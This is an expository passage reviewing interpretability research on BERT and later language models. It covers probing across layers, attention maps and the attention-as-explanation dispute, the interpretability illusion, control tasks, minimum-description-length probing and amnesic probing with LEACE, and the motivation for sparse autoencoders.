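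For some words, the BERTje probes' labels changed from right to wrong and back again across the layers. The probes labelled "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") correctly as an adjective in the lowest layers, as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and as an adjective again higher up. A part-of-speech tagger in a classical pipeline, by contrast, assigns a label once and passes it on. Probe scores can't show whether the information about "Duitstalig" remained in BERTje in some form that the probe could not read, or whether the model lost it and worked it out again.

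Models that resemble BERT can also differ in where they hold linguistic information. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet predicts the words of a sentence in varying orders, and ELECTRA learns to spot words that another network has replaced. The three models' edge-probing scores were within two points of each other on all five tasks, but XLNet held the information in earlier layers than BERT, and ELECTRA in deeper ones.

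Fayyaz and colleagues first had to deal with a flaw in the weighted sum. XLNet's word vectors are far shorter than the vectors in its later layers, so a probe may give them a high weight just to compensate for their length. An earlier study concluded from such weights that XLNet relies heavily on its word vectors for coreference, but Fayyaz and colleagues think this may be a mistake. The original BERT study is less vulnerable to this problem because BERT's vectors vary much less in length, but even small differences could affect the weights.

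They therefore measured separately how much each layer helped to compress the labels. Sending N labels, each with K possible values, takes N · log₂ K bits if the receiver has no other information. If the receiver already has the activation vectors, the sender can instead transmit a probe and any corrections to its predictions, which takes fewer bits if the labels are easy to extract. Compression is the first number of bits divided by the second, so a score of 1 means that the vectors didn't help at all. The score was 15.25 for grammatical relations in BERT's best layer but only 4.58 for coreference.

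In all three models, compression rose towards the middle layers and fell before the end. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that BERT and XLNet lose some linguistic information in the last layers because they have to turn their activations back into particular words there. ELECTRA may need to keep more of the context to recognise a replaced word. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not compare models that differed only in their training task.

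### From BERT to large language models

Two later studies tested whether similar patterns exist in larger models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) examined 25 models, from BERT to the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. They trained one probe to predict a word's dictionary form and another to predict its inflection. For "keys", the right answers are "key" and "plural".

Linear probes for a word's dictionary form were 80% to 100% accurate in the first layers and less accurate in deeper ones. The largest drop in English was in DeBERTa, a BERT-type model, where accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%. A small neural network recovered more from the deeper layers than a linear probe did, so some of the information was still there in a form that linear probes miss. Linear probes for inflection, by contrast, were at least 90% accurate at every depth in English, German, French and Russian,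 and 85% to 92% accurate in Turkish.

A curve this flat doesn't show where a model processes inflection. Inflection is usually evident from the word itself, and the residual stream can carry that information upwards, so a probe could be accurate at layer 20 even if the model had identified the inflection in layer 1. In the 2026 version of the paper, Li and Subramani report that steering works less well in the middle layers of models that strongly compress their activations there, even though probes remain accurate.

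Li and Subramani circulated an earlier version of the paper in October 2025 as *Echoes of BERT*. It applied eight linguistic tasks to the 25 models and reported syntax in the early layers and meaning in the middle ones, in line with the older BERT results. The abstract of the published version covers only dictionary forms and inflection.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a GPT-type model with 671 billion weights, using a method that relies less on probes. They compiled about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. They checked whether sentences that were close neighbours in one set had partners that were close neighbours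 in the other. They scored the match so that 0 means no relation between the two sets and 1 means the nearest neighbours coincide.

For sentences with matching grammar, the score stayed above 0.7 in all layers, as long as the researchers kept the token vectors in order. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and clearly lower again only in the last. Meaning therefore emerged later than grammar but didn't replace it. The early grammar scores are also weak evidence of parsing, because one can largely recover a sequence of parts of speech from the individual words.

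Acevedo and colleagues then tried to separate the two kinds of information. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammar and removed the component along this average from each original sentence's vector. They did the same for meaning, using averages over translations into six languages. Removing the grammar component cut a probe's best accuracy in identifying the sequence of parts of speech from 85% to 10%, while removing the meaning component left it at 85%. In a second test, the right paraphrase was among the three closest candidates for 85% of the sentences. This fell to 66% without the meaning component and rose to 90% without the grammar component.

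If DeepSeek-V3 derived meaning from grammar, one might expect removing grammar to damage meaning. The paraphrase test shows no sign of damage, but the neighbour comparison does, mostly in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing grammar may also remove word-order information that affects the comparison. In any case, information derived from grammar could remain in a later layer after grammar is removed from that layer. The sentences had at most ten words, and the researchers did not test how the removals affect the text the model generates.

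### Fixed steps or overlapping stages

The evidence is against a strict pipeline in BERT. A strict pipeline would finish one task within a few layers before starting the next, in the same order for every sentence. In BERT, gains on semantic tasks continue through nearly the whole network, later layers revise earlier labels, and the order of tasks changes with the distance between words.

In their review of the field, Graichen and colleagues describe an alternative in which representations change gradually and the stages overlap. They cite Lad and colleagues (2024) for a version for GPT-type models, where processing moves from surface cues to deeper syntactic and hierarchical structure. This view does not require a separate module for each task. It is consistent with BERT resolving an easy coreference link in layer 2 and a difficult grammatical relation only by layer 15.

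The staged view fits the results better, partly because it predicts less. Almost any network in which simple properties become readable earlier, on average, than complex ones would support it. To find out whether one stage depends on another, researchers would have to alter the earlier information and check whether the later result gets worse, as Lasri and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement.

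## Do attention maps and single directions show what BERT is doing?

Probing requires labelled sentences and a trained classifier. Attention maps seem to explain the model without either. An attention map is a grid of the weights that one head computes for a sentence, with a row for each receiving token and a column for each token it draws on. The 12-layer BERT has 144 heads, so every sentence yields 144 maps. If the row for "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" were darkest under "keys", a reader might well conclude that BERT had identified "keys" as the subject.

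Researchers use a similar shortcut for activation vectors. They pick one of the 768 numbers in BERT's vectors, find the sentences for which it is highest and look for what those sentences have in common. Both shortcuts give results that are easy to interpret, but the obvious interpretation can be wrong.

### Heads that follow grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, called attention "naturally interpretable" because each weight has a clear meaning. A head derives a query vector q from the receiving token and a key vector k from every token. Apart from a scaling constant, the weight on token j is

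A(j) = exp(q · k(j)) / Σ exp(q · k(l))

where the sum runs over all tokens l. A token whose key matches the query well gets a high weight.

Clark and colleagues treated each attention head as a classifier that needs no training. For a given word, the head's prediction is the other word to which it gives the most attention weight. They compared these predictions with the annotated trees of the Penn Treebank, and with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance from the given word. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the best head on each relation.

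| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the table") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Another head picked out an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 65% of cases. Matching the main word of each phrase worked in 52% of cases, and a simple rule-based program worked in 69%. BERT had not been trained on any of these tasks.

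No single head tracks syntax in general, though, and subject-verb agreement, the relation that matters for the agreement test, is among those tracked less well. Rogers and colleagues describe a study in which BERT's attention weights only weakly indicated subject-verb agreement and were nearly equal for all words. BERT may still use the subject. Lasri and colleagues found that the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb mostly through other tokens, in which case no head has to link the two words directly.

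Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier to combine all the attention heads. It found the right governing word for 61% of words, and for 77% when it could also weight the heads according to the two words being linked. The 77% fell to 30% when the attention maps came from a BERT whose layers had random weights. Much of English syntax can thus be recovered from the maps, but only by training a probe on them, and that probe raises the same questions as any other.

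### Attention to nothing in particular

BERT's input contains a separator token after each passage. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the separators, although an even distribution would give them about 1/64. Clark and colleagues found that when heads update the separators' own vectors, over 90% of the attention stays on the separators. This is evidence against the idea that separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because the heads should then draw on many words in those updates.

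Clark and colleagues suggest instead that attending to the separator is a "no-op", which a head uses when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also measured how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's training loss. From layer 5 upwards, the effect was very small for weights on the separator.

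The formula makes this behaviour plausible, because the weights must sum to one and so a head cannot switch itself off. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows the same effect in a simplified mathematical model, where any head that misses the relevant token must put its weight on irrelevant ones. A map also leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply, and a large weight on a short vector adds little. Rogers and colleagues report that the special tokens look less important once researchers account for the length of the weighted vectors.

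Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, estimated how many attention maps could reflect grammar or meaning. They trained BERT further on each of seven language tasks, sorted about 400 of its maps by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. Many maps showed vertical stripes from attention to special tokens, diagonals from attention to neighbouring words, a mixture of the two, or blocks from attention within each sentence of a pair. Only maps without a regular pattern seemed likely to capture grammar or meaning. These made up 32% to 61% of the maps, depending on the task, and Kovaleva and colleagues stress that this is an upper bound on the share that does so. Their candidates for subject-verb heads had diagonal maps. English subjects often stand next to their verbs, so a head that links the two looks much like one that attends to neighbouring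 words.

### What happens without the heads

A head that matches a grammatical relation may still contribute nothing to the model's output. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that gave high attention weights to links between a word and its semantic roles, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". They disabled each head by giving every token the same weight, and accuracy did not fall on any of the tasks, so the tasks apparently didn't depend on either head.

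Disabling some heads improved performance, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head and 3.2 points for a whole layer. These gains were on the two smallest datasets, so they may be partly due to chance.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from BERT and a large translation Transformer by setting their output to zero. In the translation model's encoder, which processes the source sentence, they removed each of the 96 heads in turn. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations. In BERT, they could reduce any one layer to a single head without a significant loss on an inference task. But when they removed heads throughout the network, performance dropped sharply after about 40% of BERT's heads and 20% of the translation model's were gone, although on one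 sentiment task BERT could lose up to 60%.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more from a smaller translation model. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate, added a penalty for every open gate and continued training. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's English-Russian BLEU score by only 0.15 points. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and the full model scored about 30. The heads removed last were mostly those with a recognisable function, such as attending to a neighbouring word or to a verb's object.

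The two pruning results differ partly because the extra training let the surviving heads take over from the lost ones. Voita and colleagues saw heads that had attended to neighbouring words begin to track syntax as well. So the 38 pruned heads could be replaced even if they had been doing useful work. Models that started out with equally few heads translated somewhat worse than the pruned ones.

The link between importance and a recognisable function may not hold for BERT. Rogers and colleagues cite evidence that most of its most important heads are not even potentially interpretable. According to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025), more recent causal work suggests that a head's effect can depend on context and on the other heads. A label such as "the direct-object head" may therefore describe a head's most visible behaviour but not its contribution to the output.

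### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before BERT, researchers often used attention to explain single predictions. For example, they would highlight the words with the highest attention weights in a film review and present them as the reason the model had classified it as negative. Jain and Wallace objected to this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They mainly tested recurrent networks with one attention layer, not Transformers. These recurrent networks produce a vector for each word, average the vectors using the attention weights, and predict from the average.

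One premise of Jain and Wallace's argument is that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with the change in output after deleting a word. The rank correlation between attention and gradients (1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation) was only about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts on hockey and baseball. Both figures rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. This suggests that agreement was low because a recurrent network's vector at one word also contains information about the others, so a high weight on a position is not necessarily a high weight on the word there. The same applies to BERT, whose layers repeatedly mix information between tokens.

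The other premise is that if the model had attended to different words, its prediction should have changed. For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01, and they often found very different ones. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while the new ones highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction. They concluded that neither word could be *the* reason for the prediction. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words determine the diagnosis.

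Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights, because they thought an explanation need not be the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for every text. An average film review has 179 weights and the output is a single number, so we would expect many combinations to give the same result.

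Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original networks' predictions while attending to different words. The new networks classified as well as the originals with clearly different attention weights, though the weights could not differ as much as in the earlier search. They then gave various sets of attention weights to a classifier that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify important words, they should help this classifier too. The table shows its F1 scores.

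| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Single sentences | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 86.3 | 81.2 | 40.4 | 87.3 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 88.8 | 81.7 | 69.9 | 92.0 |
| Original network | 90.5 | 82.4 | 75.3 | 93.1 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 70.0 | 59.2 | 50.3 | 93.2 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, but the alternative weights did worse than equal weights on film reviews and single sentences. On two other tasks, sorting news or forum posts by topic, the original network did almost as well with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded these tasks because attention weights that barely improve performance can't explain much.

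Later work complicates both positions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that without knowing which explanations are plausible for a dataset, nobody can tell whether different attention weights are deceptive or a second valid explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not train imitators to produce different weights for question answering and natural language inference. Text classification, where most of the dispute took place, may be unusually easy for the imitators.

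Jain and Wallace are right that a map of attention weights does not establish which words caused a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that it should not pass for the one faithful account. But trained weights are not arbitrary, because they contain information about which words matter. An explanation can also be plausible to people without being faithful to the model. Clark and colleagues avoid much of the dispute because they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not why it made a given prediction. Their accuracies support their claim about what can be read from the model.

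### An interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a similar problem with activation vectors. They represented each sentence by the final-layer vector at the special token at the start of BERT's input. They call this vector's 768 coordinates neurons, but these are not the neurons of an MLP block, which come directly after a nonlinear function. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, that function makes individual MLP neurons more likely to be meaningful, so the result may not fully apply to them.

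Among Quora questions, the sentences with the highest values for coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and reported historical events. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone with only one of these datasets would have confidently concluded that the coordinate had one clear meaning.

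To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked them to note any pattern the sentences shared. Each set contained the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction in the vector space, or randomly selected sentences. Annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or random ones. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern for 20 of 25 coordinates, 27 of 33 random directions and 4 of 29 random selections. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

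The researchers give three causes for the illusion. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so each dataset's top sentences come from a different region. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together within a region, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction as a whole has nothing to do with that topic. Third, some annotators were much more inclined to see patterns than others. A few odd sentences accounted for many of the top examples from Quora, but the illusion persisted without them.

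Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that some directions do have a stable meaning. They checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a coordinate's value rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets, which is a small share but far above chance. A list of top examples is a poor way to find such directions, because a sentence has many properties and its neighbours may share the wrong one.

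Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the study as evidence that neurons are polysemantic. Its result for random directions is a bigger problem, because they seemed meaningful about as often as the coordinates did. A convincing label is therefore no evidence that the model uses the labelled unit to represent anything. This affects every later method that names a unit after its top examples, including automated labelling of sparse autoencoder latents. Researchers need to test a label on text from other sources and on examples with moderate activations, and to show that the method that produced the unit does better than random directions under the same procedure.

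## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe for parts of speech can get most words right by memorising each word's usual label and recognising the word from its activation vector. Comparing the probe with baselines such as untrained networks or word vectors from a lookup table doesn't show how much of its score comes from memorising.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Cabinet" might become an adverb, and it then counted as an adverb in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They call this a control task, and define

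selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did 0.1 points better on the real labels but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on in the parse tree, this kind of probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity for parts of speech to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

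Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Its higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that words are easier to recognise there. Other small differences between layers, like those behind the pipeline claims about BERT, may have the same explanation.

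In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that control tasks are unlike language because they give each word one fixed random label, while a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based probe scored 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activation vectors contain the word's identity, which determines its random label, so low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise labels, but not that it relied on memory for the real ones.

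Researchers still use control probes, adapted to whatever shortcut seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a vector from the model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. Work on sparse autoencoders also needed random baselines, for much the same reason.

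### Information and effort

Pimentel and colleagues also have a more fundamental objection. If probing is supposed to measure how much information BERT's vectors R contain about a property T, the natural measure is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains of it for someone who knows the vectors. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else. Processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) can't be larger than I(T; S). It can't be smaller either, as long as no two sentences ever get exactly the same vectors, because one could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. BERT's vectors thus contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does. An untrained network that keeps all sentences distinct would pass this test too.

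On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the vectors encode syntax or the probe has learned the task. A probe's errors can only cause researchers to underestimate the information in the vectors, so they should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. Without any information about an English word, the uncertainty about its part of speech was 3.61 bits. Vectors from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, reduced this to 0.39 bits, and BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23. For part of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

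In Turkish, BERT's vectors seemed to contain 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than fastText's. In theory they can't contain less, because they also determine which word it is. The probes had evidently failed to extract everything from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the useful question is how easily a probe can extract the information, but left others to define "easily". *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later offered a measure that accounts for the limited data. By that measure, processing can increase information, so a network can make a property more accessible without learning anything that wasn't in the text.

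Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed a measure of how easily a probe can read a property, the message length that Fayyaz and colleagues used to compare BERT with its relatives. In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, encode a larger batch, and continue until the receiver has all the labels. If the property is easy to read from the vectors, the probe learns it from the first few batches and the remaining labels need very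 few bits.

The table shows the results for ELMo, with message lengths in thousands of bits. Without the vectors, the labels would take about 5,100.

| Vectors | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

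On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten different probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels or was otherwise misleading in eight of them, while message length gave the right result in all ten. A second version of the method removes unneeded units from the probe. On the first contextual layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

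Message length is a better measure than accuracy because a probe that finds simple regularities produces a shorter message than one that memorises. A later layer could also most plausibly use simple regularities. But a property can be easy to extract even if the model doesn't use it to make predictions.

### Information the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks retain information that is useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks on about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained other networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both kinds for tense on new sentences, where guessing would be right half the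 time.

For one recurrent network, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed pairs. The results for the number of the subject and of the object were similar. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and almost the same for both kinds of training.

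Ravichander and colleagues then removed language from the experiment. The networks received two strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". In one version, half of the strings also contained a "c" at a random later position, irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity tend not to discard what is irrelevant to the task.

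None of these networks was a Transformer, so the figures don't carry over to BERT. But the experiments do show that a model doesn't necessarily need the information a probe can read from it. Assuming that it does is no safer for larger networks, which have more room for information they don't need. Ravichander and colleagues consider a probe's failure more informative than its success.

### Removing a property

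In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing the whole property from its activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, then deleted the direction the probe relied on.

Suppose activation vectors had only two numbers, with "keys" at (3, 1), "cabinets" at (1, 3), "key" at (−1, −3) and "cabinet" at (−3, −1). A probe with the weights w = (1, 1) adds the two numbers and gets 4 for both plurals and −4 for both singulars, so it identifies the number perfectly. To remove its direction, we replace each vector x with

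x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

For "keys", w · x is 4 and w · w is 2, so x′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). For "key", x′ = (−1, −3) + 2 × (1, 1), which is also (1, −1). "Cabinet" and "cabinets" both end up at (−1, 1). The new vectors still differ between the two nouns, but no longer between singular and plural.

BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and a second probe can often find the property in a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained probes one after another, deleting the directions each one used, until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered final-layer vectors. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. With its vectors intact and the words visible in the input, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

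| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
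| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT's predictions depend on parts of speech or something closely tied to them. Phrase boundaries were easy for a probe to read, but removing them did no harm, perhaps because BERT had finished using them in earlier layers. When the word to be predicted was masked, removing phrase boundaries reduced performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

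Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations among the properties that BERT uses, but the evidence is weak. Their method deleted 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's representation, and almost any deletion that large would have ruined the predictions. When the word was masked, deleting the same number of random directions did exactly as much damage as the targeted deletion.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero (p = 0.87). This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six data points only a very strong correlation would have stood out from chance. The raw accuracies also aren't comparable across properties, since always giving the most common label is right 86% of the time for entities but only 11% for grammatical relations. The phrase boundaries are a more convincing counterexample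 to the idea that a property must be useful to the model if a probe can read it.

The method can also show which predictions depend most on a property. When BERT had to restore masked words, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech labels cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The altered model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". BERT apparently needs the part of speech mainly to know that a small grammatical word belongs in the gap.

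Removing the labels from one layer at a time gave results that did not match the classical pipeline. With visible words, parts of speech mattered most in layer 11 of 12, although probes could read them with over 80% accuracy in every layer. With masked words, they mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12. The layers where a probe reads a property best are therefore not necessarily the layers where removing it does the most harm.

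Lasri and colleagues applied erasure to the agreement test. They found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number to choose the verb form, and uses separate encodings for nouns and verbs. A direction that a probe finds at the noun "keys" may therefore be the wrong one to remove at the verb.

### Collateral damage and hidden traces

Erasure may also hurt performance by removing properties that are merely correlated with the label, because the probe finds whatever helps to predict it. For instance, a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the damaged model and retraining its output layer. This restored the word predictions for parts of speech, entities and phrase boundaries, so the missing labels were enough to explain the damage, but it didn't fully restore them for grammatical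 relations.

LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, reduces such damage. It relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average activation vector. In the two-number example, the plural words average (2, 2) and the singular words (−2, −2), and the projection moves both averages to (0, 0). LEACE computes the smallest change to the vectors that makes the label averages equal, without training one probe after another. For the 41 grammatical relations above, it has to remove at most 40 directions instead of 738.

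Even exact linear erasure can leave the property encoded nonlinearly. If the singular words lay on a small circle around the origin and the plural words on a larger one, their averages would be identical and every linear probe would fail. A network could still tell them apart by their distance from the centre, and BERT's MLP blocks can perform such nonlinear operations. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible. Probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points.

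Erasure can thus make a property look important when the harm came from removing something else, or unimportant when the model can still access it. The first error is less likely when random deletions of the same size do little harm, as with the 12 part-of-speech labels. Elazar and colleagues describe the removed information as an approximation and advise caution about causal conclusions. Researchers can train more flexible interventions to find the right part of the activations, but this again raises the possibility that the method has learned the task itself.

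### Tests on newer models

Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote the study on irrelevant information, reviewed the promises and shortcomings of probing in 2022. His critique may not be the only reason probing later declined, because Graichen and colleagues report that research on syntax in Transformers as a whole also peaked that year. Interventions haven't become standard practice, as only 19% of the studies in their review used them.

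In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with better probe scores are also better at grammar. They trained three kinds of syntax probe, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, on 32 open models with up to eight billion weights. They compared the probes' success at recovering parse trees with the models' accuracy on the BLiMP sentence pairs.

None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. For subject-verb agreement, the structural probe's scores explained about 1% of the variation between models. The only significant correlation was with the agreement of words like "themselves", and Agarwal and colleagues distrust it because a control probe that had learned only about word meanings could also correlate strongly with a single grammar test. For individual sentences from some of the hardest test sets, they also checked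 whether the probe found the crucial link between words, such as subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the right sentence. The two results matched in only 40% to 60% of cases.

These results are a good reason not to measure grammatical ability by probe score, but they don't show that the models ignore syntax. Some of the mismatch may come from the probe, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found that nouns near the verb easily mislead the structural probe. Differences between models are also hard to predict when most models have similar scores.

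*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared models' answers with probe results on the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the first right and the second wrong. The study tested seven models on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. The gap between probe and answers was largest in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights. It correctly answered who would leave in 25% of the "promised" sentences, while a linear probe on its activations reached 90%.

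The probe may have used a shortcut, so this result may not mean that the model has the answer and fails to use it. "Promised" always goes with the first noun, so recognising the verb is enough. Lu and colleagues therefore tested the probes on verbs absent from their training data. Accuracy on the "promised" type dropped by at least 30 points in the six smaller models. It stayed high only in the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, at 94% on new verbs.

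That larger model chose the right paraphrase for just 58% of the "promised" sentences, which again suggests that it doesn't use all the information a probe can read. But it was right 94% and 96% of the time in two other versions of the test, which averaged over the order of the answer options. The gap between the probe and the model therefore depends heavily on how the researchers put the question. The model can usually give the answer where the probe is trustworthy. It does badly in cases where the probe may only be recognising verbs.

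Lu and colleagues also tried adding the probe's direction to the small Qwen3 model's activations, but this corrected none of its 18 wrong answers on "promised" sentences at any strength they tried. Patching in activation vectors from other sentences did help, and worked best at layer 26, ten layers after the one where the probe was most accurate. The share of answers corrected was 37 percentage points higher with vectors from sentences the model had answered correctly than with vectors from sentences it had got wrong. In two models without instruction tuning, patching worked best at or near the probe's best layer. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves the information that the output depends on to later layers. The failure of steering is less surprising if the small model's probe had mainly learned to recognise verbs. The same test would be more informative on the 14-billion-weight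 model, where the probe also works on new verbs.

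## How does a sparse autoencoder split activations into features?

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to label, so probing misses anything a model represents that linguists haven't named. Researchers who wanted to discover features without choosing labels in advance first tried to interpret individual neurons, often without success. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text. When OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, only 5,203 of the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

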